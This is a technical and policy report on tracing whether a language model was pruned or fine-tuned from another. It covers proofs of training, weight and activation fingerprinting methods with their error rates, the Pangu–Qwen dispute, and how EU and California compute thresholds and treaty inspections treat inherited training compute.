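| zkLLMPoT | the finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 78,000 steps one after another would take more than two years. VeriLoRA can prove fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights, the largest size for which the review lists proofs of training steps. Proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. The method is practical at this size only because low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical addition of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

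*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for the same kind of fine-tuning. Its method combines the proofs of all the steps into one 4.1 MB file, which a laptop can check in less than a fifth of a second. The paper estimates that low-rank fine-tuning makes the proof problem about ten times smaller than updating all the weights would.

At VeriLoRA's 249 seconds per step, proving the pruning record's 1,000 steps would occupy one chip for almost three days. It would probably take longer, because the record involves retraining all the remaining weights. Liang and colleagues say that proving every step of a large language model's full training is impractical with current techniques.

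Their own system avoids the problem by proving a different claim. The developer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, and the proof shows the score of the committed weights on those texts. The developer therefore can't tune the weights to the test or substitute another model. The proof doesn't cover how the developer obtained the weights, so a pruned copy of somebody else's model would get a valid proof of its score, just as a model trained from scratch would.

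### Why correct steps don't identify their start

Suppose one developer trained a model and another downloaded a copy. Both set the same weights to zero and retrain with exactly the same data, random seed and arithmetic, so their records of pruning and retraining are identical bit for bit. No test of those records alone can show which developer trained the original. A cryptographic proof of the pruning and retraining can't show it either, because both developers can truthfully prove the same statement.

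A commitment to the pruned weights fixes the values retraining starts from, but the developer could have trained, bought or stolen those weights. To find out which, the verifier needs evidence from before retraining, such as a record of the original training, going back to starting weights generated from a seed. Including the trainer's identity in that seed, as Zhao and colleagues propose, would also link the record to a person or company. Adding the identity only when retraining starts would show who did the retraining.

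This is the chain of trust from the original scheme. The later protocols still need it, but they make each link more reliable.

### Pruning a model to make proofs cheaper

A developer can also have an honest reason to prune a model before proving something about it. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) prunes trained image classifiers to reduce the work of proving that an output came from a particular model.

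In Maheri and colleagues' proof system, each weight in a layer's sum adds an equation. The three-weight layer from the section on fine-pruning, y = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, needs three equations. Setting a weight to zero makes its equation unnecessary, and they prove that leaving it out doesn't weaken the proof. Scattered zeros therefore save work here, although they rarely speed up ordinary chips.

They also rescale the weights to narrow the range of values inside the network, which shrinks the tables needed for non-linear functions. For ReLU units this leaves every output unchanged. For smoother functions the outputs change slightly. The results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 were:

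| Version | Memory for the proof | Time to make the proof | Accuracy in the proof system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120.2 GB | 564 seconds | 67.9% |
| Half the weights removed | 60.7 GB | 368 seconds | |
| Half the weights removed, rest rescaled | 39.8 GB | 307 seconds | 67.2% |

The proof covers only the calculation of an output from the pruned weights. It doesn't cover the earlier training or pruning, or show that the original model would have given the same output. A provider who promised customers the original model would therefore need to tell them about the pruning, and an auditor who tested the original would need to test the pruned version too.

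## Detecting descent from the finished model

The checks in the last two sections rely on a record from the prover. If there is no record, or nobody trusts it, a verifier can still compare the suspect model's weights, activations (the values that units produce for a given input) or outputs with those of its possible ancestor. Researchers call a measurement of any of these a fingerprint if it changes little when somebody modifies a model but differs between unrelated models.

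Many fingerprinting studies use Sheared LLaMA as a test case. Its developers pruned the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 to 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and then trained the smaller models further. They also released the pruned models from before this further training. The origin of these models is public, so a method that finds no link to Llama 2 has failed.

### Weights, and quantities that survive reordering

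The most direct measure is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 for long, unrelated lists. Setting the smaller half (by magnitude) of a bell-shaped set of weights to zero leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists values of 0.956 to 0.962 for three copies of Llama 2 with unstructured sparsity, so this comparison easily detects their descent.

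Comparing weights position by position fails to detect descent after structured pruning. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similarity of 0.02 to 0.03 between Llama 2 and the Sheared LLaMA models, no higher than the average of 0.03 for unrelated models. Removing whole rows and columns moves the remaining weights to new positions, so the comparison no longer pairs each weight with its original.

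Reordering the units has the same effect. The four-weight network (2, −3, 4, 1) and its swapped version (−3, 2, 1, 4) compute the same function, but their cosine similarity is −0.13. Some combinations of weights stay the same after the swap, apart from their order. For example, multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives 8 and −3 for the first network and −3 and 8 for the second. Doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves its product unchanged.

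Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, apply this idea to attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the others. Two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, jointly set these strengths. Certain changes to the two matrices cancel out when they are multiplied together, so SELF works with the products. For each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values σ of W_QW_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues λ of W_QᵀW_K. Both kinds of number describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in particular directions, and neither depends on the order of the units. After scaling each list to length 1, SELF adds up the differences between models A and B:

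$$d(A,B)=\sum_{l=1}^{8}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\Big(\lvert\sigma^A_{l,i}-\sigma^B_{l,i}\rvert+\lvert\lambda^A_{l,i}-\lambda^B_{l,i}\rvert\Big)$$

Take a single layer with only two singular values and leave out the eigenvalues:

| Model | Singular values | Scaled to length 1 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 3 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 |
| Original with units reordered | 4 and 3 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 |
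| Lightly retrained copy | 4 and 2.8 | 0.82 and 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated model | 24 and 7 | 0.96 and 0.28 | 0.48 |

With all eight layers, the Sheared LLaMA models are at distances of 9.8 to 23.3 from Llama 2. The nearest of ten unrelated models, Mistral-7B, is at 34.5. A copy pruned with Wanda to unstructured sparsity is much closer, at 3.0.

SELF treats any distance below 24 as evidence of descent, a limit chosen after these distances were known. The most distant Sheared LLaMA model falls only just below it. Distances for related and unrelated models overlap if SELF uses the last eight layers instead of the first eight. SELF classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages, but 24 was chosen partly because it gave the best accuracy there. The separation could be smaller on models that weren't used to make these choices.

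### Activations

Comparing activations avoids the problem of matching weights. The verifier gives both models the same inputs and records, for each model, which inputs produce similar activations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) then measures how closely the two patterns match. It equals 1 if the patterns are the same, and it works even if the models have different numbers of units. REEF, a fingerprinting method from 2024, applies CKA to the activations of one layer.

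Tang, Wu and colleagues found that the usual way of calculating CKA gives values that are too high when there are few inputs and many units. With 200 inputs and 8,192 units, two sets of random numbers had a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001.

The correction did not solve the other problem, which is that separately trained language models come to organise their inputs in similar ways. Seven unrelated models still had corrected similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for much of the resemblance. One small Qwen model was closer to a separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

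*ATTNDIFF* measures how a model's attention changes when one word of a prompt changes. It uses 60 pairs of prompts, such as statements that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For every attention component, it subtracts one prompt's attention pattern from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. It then uses CKA to compare these values across the 60 pairs.

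TrFP, the method that Tang, Wu and colleagues propose instead, follows the activations from layer to layer. For each input and layer, it records three numbers:

- the size of the change the layer makes, relative to the activations entering it
- how this relative size differs from the previous layer's
- the total distance from the activations before the first layer

If the activations entering a layer have length 10 and the layer moves them by 2, the first number is 0.2. If the first number for the previous layer was 0.5, the second number is −0.3. Reordering units doesn't change lengths or distances, so all three numbers stay the same. Before comparing models, TrFP subtracts the average over 200 inputs at each layer, which leaves only the differences between inputs.

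Pruning weakens some activation fingerprints. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Four relatives of Llama 3.1, modified without pruning, had similarities of 0.69 to 0.95 with one another. A pruned relative had similarities of only 0.29 to 0.34 with those four, still above the scores for unrelated models, which were below 0.1.

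### Outputs

A verifier who can only query a model has to judge its descent from its outputs. Tickets retrained from the same early weights agree with one another more than separately trained networks do, so agreement is some evidence of descent. But fine-tuning a language model for a new purpose can easily hide that evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared models' next-token probabilities and found that CodeLlama, a programming model Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did.

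The *ATTNDIFF* paper compares three fingerprints based on outputs. One uses the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. LLMMap uses the text of the model's answers, and ProFlingo uses prompts constructed to draw a particular unusual answer from the original model.

The following table gives each method's result for Llama 2 and five descendants. Llemma is a mathematics model made from CodeLlama, with about 700 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2. A close match gives a low value for SELF, which measures distance, and a high value for all other methods.

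| Method | 1.3B, just pruned | 1.3B, trained further | 2.7B, just pruned | 2.7B, trained further | Llemma, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| SELF (distance) | 23.3 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.986 |
| TrFP | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.9995 |
| Next-token scores | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.64 |
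| LLMMap | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| ProFlingo | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

SELF, AttnDiff and TrFP all connect the pruned models to Llama 2, and further training after pruning doesn't hide the link. Next-token scores are almost unaffected by pruning but drop after long fine-tuning. ProFlingo loses most of its signal in both cases.

TrFP gives an oddly high similarity of 0.9996 between Llama 2 and a version of the 2.7-billion model further trained on conversations, although the same model before that training scores only 0.910. This seems more likely to be an error in the test than a real effect, because extra training shouldn't remove nearly all the difference between a pruned model and its ancestor, and neither SELF nor AttnDiff shows such a jump.

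### A test that gives a p-value

A similarity of 0.9 means little unless the verifier knows how often unrelated models reach it. Zhu and colleagues therefore test the null hypothesis that the two models started from independently drawn random weights. The test relies on the order of a network's units being arbitrary. Ordinary training treats all the units in a layer alike, so reordering the initial units would produce the same trained network with its units in the new order.

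The verifier shuffles the units of model A many times and measures how closely each shuffled version matches model B. If the models are independent, A's real order should match B no better than a shuffled one. If it matches better, the two models probably share an origin. If k of T shuffled versions match B at least as well as the real one, the p-value is about (k + 1)/(T + 1). With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.01.

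A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B and tests whether the paired units come in the same order in both models. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the order is random if the models are independent. The test computes a p-value for each layer and combines them.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same seven-billion-weight architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared an ancestor. The faster test detected all 69, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. They also trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. None of the tests gave a p-value below 0.01 for this pair, so training on the same data was not enough to produce a match.

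The test's guarantee about false positives holds as long as one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way, so an owner can test somebody else's model without trusting its supplier. But the test can miss a copy whose units are in a different order, and it requires both models to have the same architecture, which pruned copies often don't share with the original.

For these cases, Zhu and colleagues propose a second test. Many language models compute each hidden value as the product of two numbers, each produced by a different weight matrix. The test matches the units of model A to those of model B twice, once using the activations from the first matrix and once using those from the second. If the models are related, the two matchings should agree, even if the units differ in order or number. The result is not an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on the 141 independent model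 pairs. The test found matching layers between Llama 2 and both Sheared LLaMA models.

The test can also identify which parts of the original model a pruned model inherited. Meta pruned the 28-layer Llama 3.2-3B from the 32-layer Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layers it had kept. In the first layer, the 8,192 surviving units were spread across the original 14,336, rather than being the first 8,192.

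### False positives and accusations

A verifier who compares one suspect with 1,000 unrelated models, using a method that wrongly reports a match 1% of the time, should expect ten false matches. For a test with valid p-values, the usual correction for multiple tests solves this, and the tiny p-values above would easily remain significant. A fingerprint with a fixed threshold, such as a similarity of 0.5, can't be corrected in a comparable way until someone measures how unrelated models score.

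Measurements of how often AttnDiff wrongly flags unrelated models disagree. In AttnDiff's own evaluation, a threshold of 0.25 caught all 36 related models but also flagged eight of 33 unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.90 flagged no unrelated models but missed eight related ones. When Tang, Wu and colleagues ran AttnDiff on 672 unrelated pairs with a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly reported 71% of them as related. They built their own prompt pairs, which might explain part of the difference.

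Using REEF, the SELF team measured similarities of 0.19 to 0.24 between Llama 2 and seven unrelated models. Tang, Wu and colleagues found values above 0.5 for every unrelated pair, using the same question set, number of questions and layer but different models. Researchers who propose a fingerprint usually run the comparisons with rival methods themselves, so a neutral test would be more convincing than any of these figures.

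TrFP made no mistakes on the same 672 unrelated pairs, nor on 98 related ones. But the unrelated pairs came from only seven model families, which form 21 combinations. If all models in a family behave alike, the experiment amounts to 21 independent trials, and 21 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 13%. This is weak support for a public accusation, even though TrFP did best of the six methods compared.

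An accuser can also cause a false match on purpose by choosing the inputs. The SELF paper shows this with HuRef, an older fingerprint. Searching for suitable inputs raised the similarity between Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%, without changing either model. Methods that depend on inputs therefore need a neutral party to choose them. SELF and the faster independence test can work from the weights alone, which prevents this manipulation.

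Even a correct match doesn't prove wrongdoing, because many developers publish their weights for others to build on. Whether a descendant is legitimate depends on the licence and on what its developer said about its origin. The tool *modelDNA* (2026) reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from a given model, and gives the scores of unrelated pairs for comparison.

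### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 72 billion weights. In a paper posted on GitHub four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple fingerprint based on the standard deviation of a model's attention weights. The method calculates this for each of the four attention matrices in every layer, giving four curves that show how the standard deviation changes from the first layer to the last. It then calculates the correlation between the corresponding curves of two models.

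For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging about 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, also had very similar curves. Yoon and colleagues suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights and then training it further. As a check, they compared an openly upcycled Qwen model with its parent and again found similar curves.

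Other evidence came from Huawei's published code, which contained a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and called it the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence about the code, not the weights. The Decoder reported that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

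A major objection to the method is that a standard deviation discards almost all the information in a matrix. The lists (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) have the same standard deviation, although only half their entries match. Two developers who use similar architectures and training settings could get similar curves without sharing any weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that models from the same series are hard to distinguish with this method, because their shared architecture and training process make them more similar.

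Yoon and colleagues' own figures support this. Different models within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, not far below the 0.927 for Pangu. Huawei and Alibaba are separate companies, though, so a shared training process is a less obvious explanation for the similarity between their models. *modelDNA* notes that people argued about the Pangu figure for days, until somebody compared it with the results for unrelated pairs.

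The correlations were a good reason to investigate, but they don't establish that Huawei reused Alibaba's weights. Matching individual units, as in the test for pruned models, would give stronger evidence. Investigators could also use a training record to test Huawei's denial directly. When Upstage was later accused on the basis of similar weights, it presented checkpoints and logs within a day, and the accuser apologised.

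### Marks that an owner adds before release

In 2021 Xuxi Chen and colleagues proposed hiding a signature in the mask of a lottery ticket, so that an owner doesn't have to rely on accidental similarities to detect descent. They argued that finding a good mask takes so much computation that the mask is worth protecting. The owner arranges some of the mask's zeros and ones to encode a message, and a verifier with access to the weights reads it from the positions of the zeros.

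A lottery ticket can carry an owner's signature in its pattern of zeroed weights because retraining normally leaves the zeros in place. Chen and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers and reported that the signature survived fine-tuning and some further pruning. The signature identifies whoever marked the ticket, who may not have trained the original network. To settle a dispute, the owner would also need evidence of when they added the mark.

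Later marks can be detected without access to the weights. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, PROSE. The owner fine-tunes a model to phrase its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, using private sentence structures. A verifier then asks 100 new questions on the subject and counts the answers that use one of these structures. More than 22 such answers count as proof of ownership. The mark was detectable in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, and the conditions included pruning and fine-tuning.

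The mark also passed to models trained only on the marked model's answers. An owner may welcome this, but a match therefore doesn't show that anybody copied the weights. Zhu and colleagues' test classifies such a model as independent if it started from its own random weights.

### What a match leaves open

A match doesn't show how much training came after the copying. TrFP gives a similarity above 0.999 both for a version of Llama 2 trained on 5 million more tokens and for Llemma, which was trained on 700 billion more. SELF's distances vary more but don't measure the amount of training either. A version trained on 1.8 billion more tokens is closer to Llama 2 (0.46) than the one trained on 5 million (0.85), and further training reduced the smaller Sheared LLaMA model's distance from Llama 2 from 23.3 to 16.8.

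The test's exact p-values are valid whatever data the developers used. This makes the test reliable, but it also means that its result gives no information about the training data.

Most of these measures are symmetric, so they can't determine which model came first. Zhu and colleagues note that their tests don't distinguish a model and its fine-tuned copy from two copies of a common ancestor. For example, CodeLlama and the chatbot Vicuna 1.5 both come from Llama 2, but neither comes from the other. If one model contains a selection of the other's units, pruning is a natural explanation, but developers can also build larger models from smaller ones. A reliably dated record is better evidence of which model came first.

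It is also unclear how well these tests would work on lottery tickets, because the experiments on pruned models used copies that inherited the original's trained weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random starting weights leave a fingerprint that lasts through training. A ticket retrained from the original's initial weights would therefore probably match the original, and the two are not independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. A mask moved to new random weights is a harder case because the resulting network inherits only the pattern of zeros. In earlier experiments, such a network's answers differed from the first network's about as much as those of a separately trained network.

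The developer in the previous section downloaded a public model, pruned it and kept a truthful record of the retraining. Even if the developer never named the original model, a descent test could connect the pruned weights to it. The verifier would then know that the 1,000 recorded steps were not all of the training.

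## Declared training compute when a model descends from another

Once a descent test has linked a pruned model to its original, rules based on training compute have to specify whether the original's training counts. Retraining the pruned Llama-3.1-8B took about 0.19% as much compute as Meta's original training. If a developer declares only the retraining, the figure is accurate but a poor indicator of what the model can do. Declaring the sum attributes all of the original's training compute to the pruned model, even if pruning destroyed most of what that training produced.

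### What counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations for counting a model as general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

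The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For most models, it is the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, providers count all the computation that contributed to its abilities, including the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data they later discard.

If a model integrates already trained weights, for example as its starting values, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards its cumulative total. The guidelines mention distillation, quantization and merging when they discuss how developers make models, but the passages on counting compute and on modified models don't mention pruning. Since a pruned model starts from trained weights, the natural reading is that its total includes the original's training. The rule about existing weights appears only in the cumulative definition,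 so it is less clear whether the original's training also counts towards the lower threshold of 10²³.

With distillation, unlike with pruning, providers need not count the computation that trained the teacher. Suppose two developers use the same large model to make small models of the same shape. The first prunes the large model and retrains what remains, while the second starts from random weights and trains on the large model's outputs. Only the first has to count the large model's training. This holds even if the first developer also uses the large model as a teacher, because the small model inherited its weights.

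In the SlimQwen experiment described earlier, inheriting weights helped more than learning from a teacher, which gives some technical basis for treating the two differently. But a teacher also passes on abilities that took a great deal of computation to create, and the cumulative total leaves that computation out.

These guidelines are the European Commission's interpretation of the Act and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10²³ as the threshold, although it dates the guidelines to 2026 instead of July 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August.

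### When the person who prunes becomes the provider

The guidelines treat a pruned model as a further stage of the original model if the original provider does the pruning, because they count everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life cycle. On that reading, Meta's pruning of Llama 3.1-8B into Llama 3.2-3B would not by itself have created a new model.

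A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute:

$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac13\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company takes on the corresponding duties.

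The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and its *General FAQ* describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional. For Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the estimated training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The pruned version with 4.5 billion weights would have to train on about 8.9 trillion tokens to use that much, almost 180 times the 50 billion in the retraining experiment.

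Pruning also weakens the argument for a relative threshold. The argument in the guidelines is that modifying a large model takes more computation than modifying a small one, because every token passes through more weights. This is true of ordinary fine-tuning, but someone who first removes half the units or layers retrains a network with half as many weights. Each token then takes half as much computation, so it takes twice as many tokens to reach the threshold, even though the model has probably changed more than it would under ordinary fine-tuning.

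Pruning without retraining uses no training compute but can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Removing half the layers of Xu and colleagues' parent model, for example, lowered its accuracy by 27 percentage points before retraining. The one-third test can't be used to determine whether such a large loss of ability is a "significant change".

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. An evaluator could compare the original and modified models' abilities across many tasks, or their answers to individual questions, which is close to measuring prediction agreement. An easier substitute would be to measure the modification itself, such as the amount of computation or data used, once experiments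 have shown how well such measures predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold because they consider that a legal and political choice.

When a modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, it is uncertain who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this, and infers that the original provider remains responsible, though it may not know about the modification. The law firm sees a possible exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name. It also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether the compute for successive modifications is added together. Eight rounds of pruning and retraining at 5% each would total 40%, although each round is well below a third.

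### California's definition

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This wording doesn't mention pruning, but retraining a pruned model fits easily under fine-tuning or material modification.

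SB 53 imposes its duties on "frontier developers", defined by the computation they themselves have used or intend to use to train a frontier model. A company that downloads a frontier model and prunes it may therefore own a frontier model without being a frontier developer. SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third test. Under both laws, the original's training thus tends to count when the model is classified, but whether the modifier has duties depends mainly on the modifier's own computation.

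### One declaration under both laws

A hypothetical company downloads a language model with 400 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, which the European Commission accepts for many language models, training the original took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company removes half the weights by cutting layers and units, then retrains the rest on 500 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations. It declares the two amounts separately.

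| Question | Operations that count | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: is it a general-purpose model? | at least 6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | yes |
| EU: is systemic risk presumed? | 1.206 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | yes |
| EU: does the company become a provider? | 6 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁵ | no, by the one-third test |
| California: is it a frontier model? | 1.206 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | yes |
| California: is the company a frontier developer? | 6 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ | no |

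No single number is enough to answer all five questions. The retraining alone used about one-seventeenth of the compute that meets the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so reporting only that figure would make the model look harmless. Reporting the sum would hide the retraining, because the guidelines ask for two significant figures in a notification and 1.206 × 10²⁶ rounds to 1.2 × 10²⁶, the figure for the original alone. The guidelines also allow an error of 30%, which is 60 times the retraining's share of the total.

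This company has little reason to conceal the original model from a European regulator. If it claimed to have trained its model from scratch, it would be declaring itself the provider of a general-purpose model, and would probably have more duties than if it told the truth. It might still lie for other reasons, such as a licence or a competition that requires original work.

A developer that pruned its own unreleased model would have much more to gain from a false declaration. Suppose it trained the large model in secret, released only the pruned version and declared 6 × 10²³ operations. The developer would avoid duties that apply to it, because the model would appear to fall below the threshold for systemic risk when its cumulative training compute is 12 times that threshold.

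Counting the parent model's training compute in full can overstate how much a descendant gained from it. Xu and colleagues removed 30 of a model's 32 layers and found no advantage over a random start, yet all of the parent's training would still count. The guidelines partly allow for this by letting a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations use benchmark results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence and keeps its duties while the Commission decides.

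### What a treaty inspector could notice

A declaration is useful only if somebody can check it. Under Shavit's 2023 proposal for domestic rules and treaties, chips in data centres occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and developers keep a record of each training run showing how those weights were produced, as in proof-of-learning. States track the sale and location of chips so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large run. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and ask for the training record behind any weights they find.

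Sampling works well for large runs because they use many chips. The guidelines include an example calculation for H100 chips running at 50% of their peak 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the hypothetical original model would use 20,000 chips for 140 days, and its pruned version would use 1,000 chips for 14 days. Retraining the pruned Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens would use one eight-chip server for four days.

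Suppose a country has 100,000 tracked chips, inspectors examine 500 at random, and every chip's log covers the whole period. These are the chances of examining at least one chip from each run:

| Run | Chips used | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Training the invented original | 20,000 | practically 100% |
| Retraining its pruned version | 1,000 | 99.3% |
| Retraining the pruned Llama model | 8 | 3.9% |

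A system that accounted for every chip-hour would in principle detect the third run too. But a run that uses eight chips for four days would be one of a vast number of ordinary jobs, and Shavit's scheme deliberately excludes consumer devices.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. It covers only development and deployment on thousands of high-end chips, so a brief retraining on one server is outside its scope. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, though verifying some would require large investments in infrastructure.

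An inspector could find the invented company's pruned weights and verify all 6 × 10²³ operations of the retraining run, but that total is far below a treaty limit of, say, 10²⁶. The inspector can show a violation only if the treaty counts inherited computation and the record covers the original model's training. If that training happened in a monitored data centre, the inspectors should already know about it, and they could link the two models by comparing their weights. If it happened before monitoring began, or in a country outside the treaty, the retraining may be the only part they can check.

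### The US advisory on DeepSeek's stated cost

A dispute from September 2026 concerns a similar omission, this time from a cost in dollars rather than a count of operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. Its technical report multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and stated that the result excluded earlier research and experiments.

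In advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call the stated cost "misleading" because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly obtained by distilling American models. The advisory also accuses Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, and alleges that the six companies together have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

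The agencies allege that DeepSeek trained on the models' outputs, not that it pruned the models or copied their weights, so comparing weights would be the wrong way to test the allegation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of distilling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and the first versions of V3 and R1 had appeared by January of that year. The list might make sense for later versions, but it can't support a claim about the $5.6 million, which refers to the first V3. The agencies' account of DeepSeek also gives no corrected cost.

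Even if the allegation is true, it would add little to V3's training compute under the EU's method of counting. If a teacher that uses 100 billion weights per token generated ten billion tokens of private training data, that would add 2 × 10²¹ operations, at two operations per weight for each token. This is less than 0.1% of the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train V3, which used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The guidelines exclude the computation that trained the teacher, which would be far larger than the computation that generated the data.
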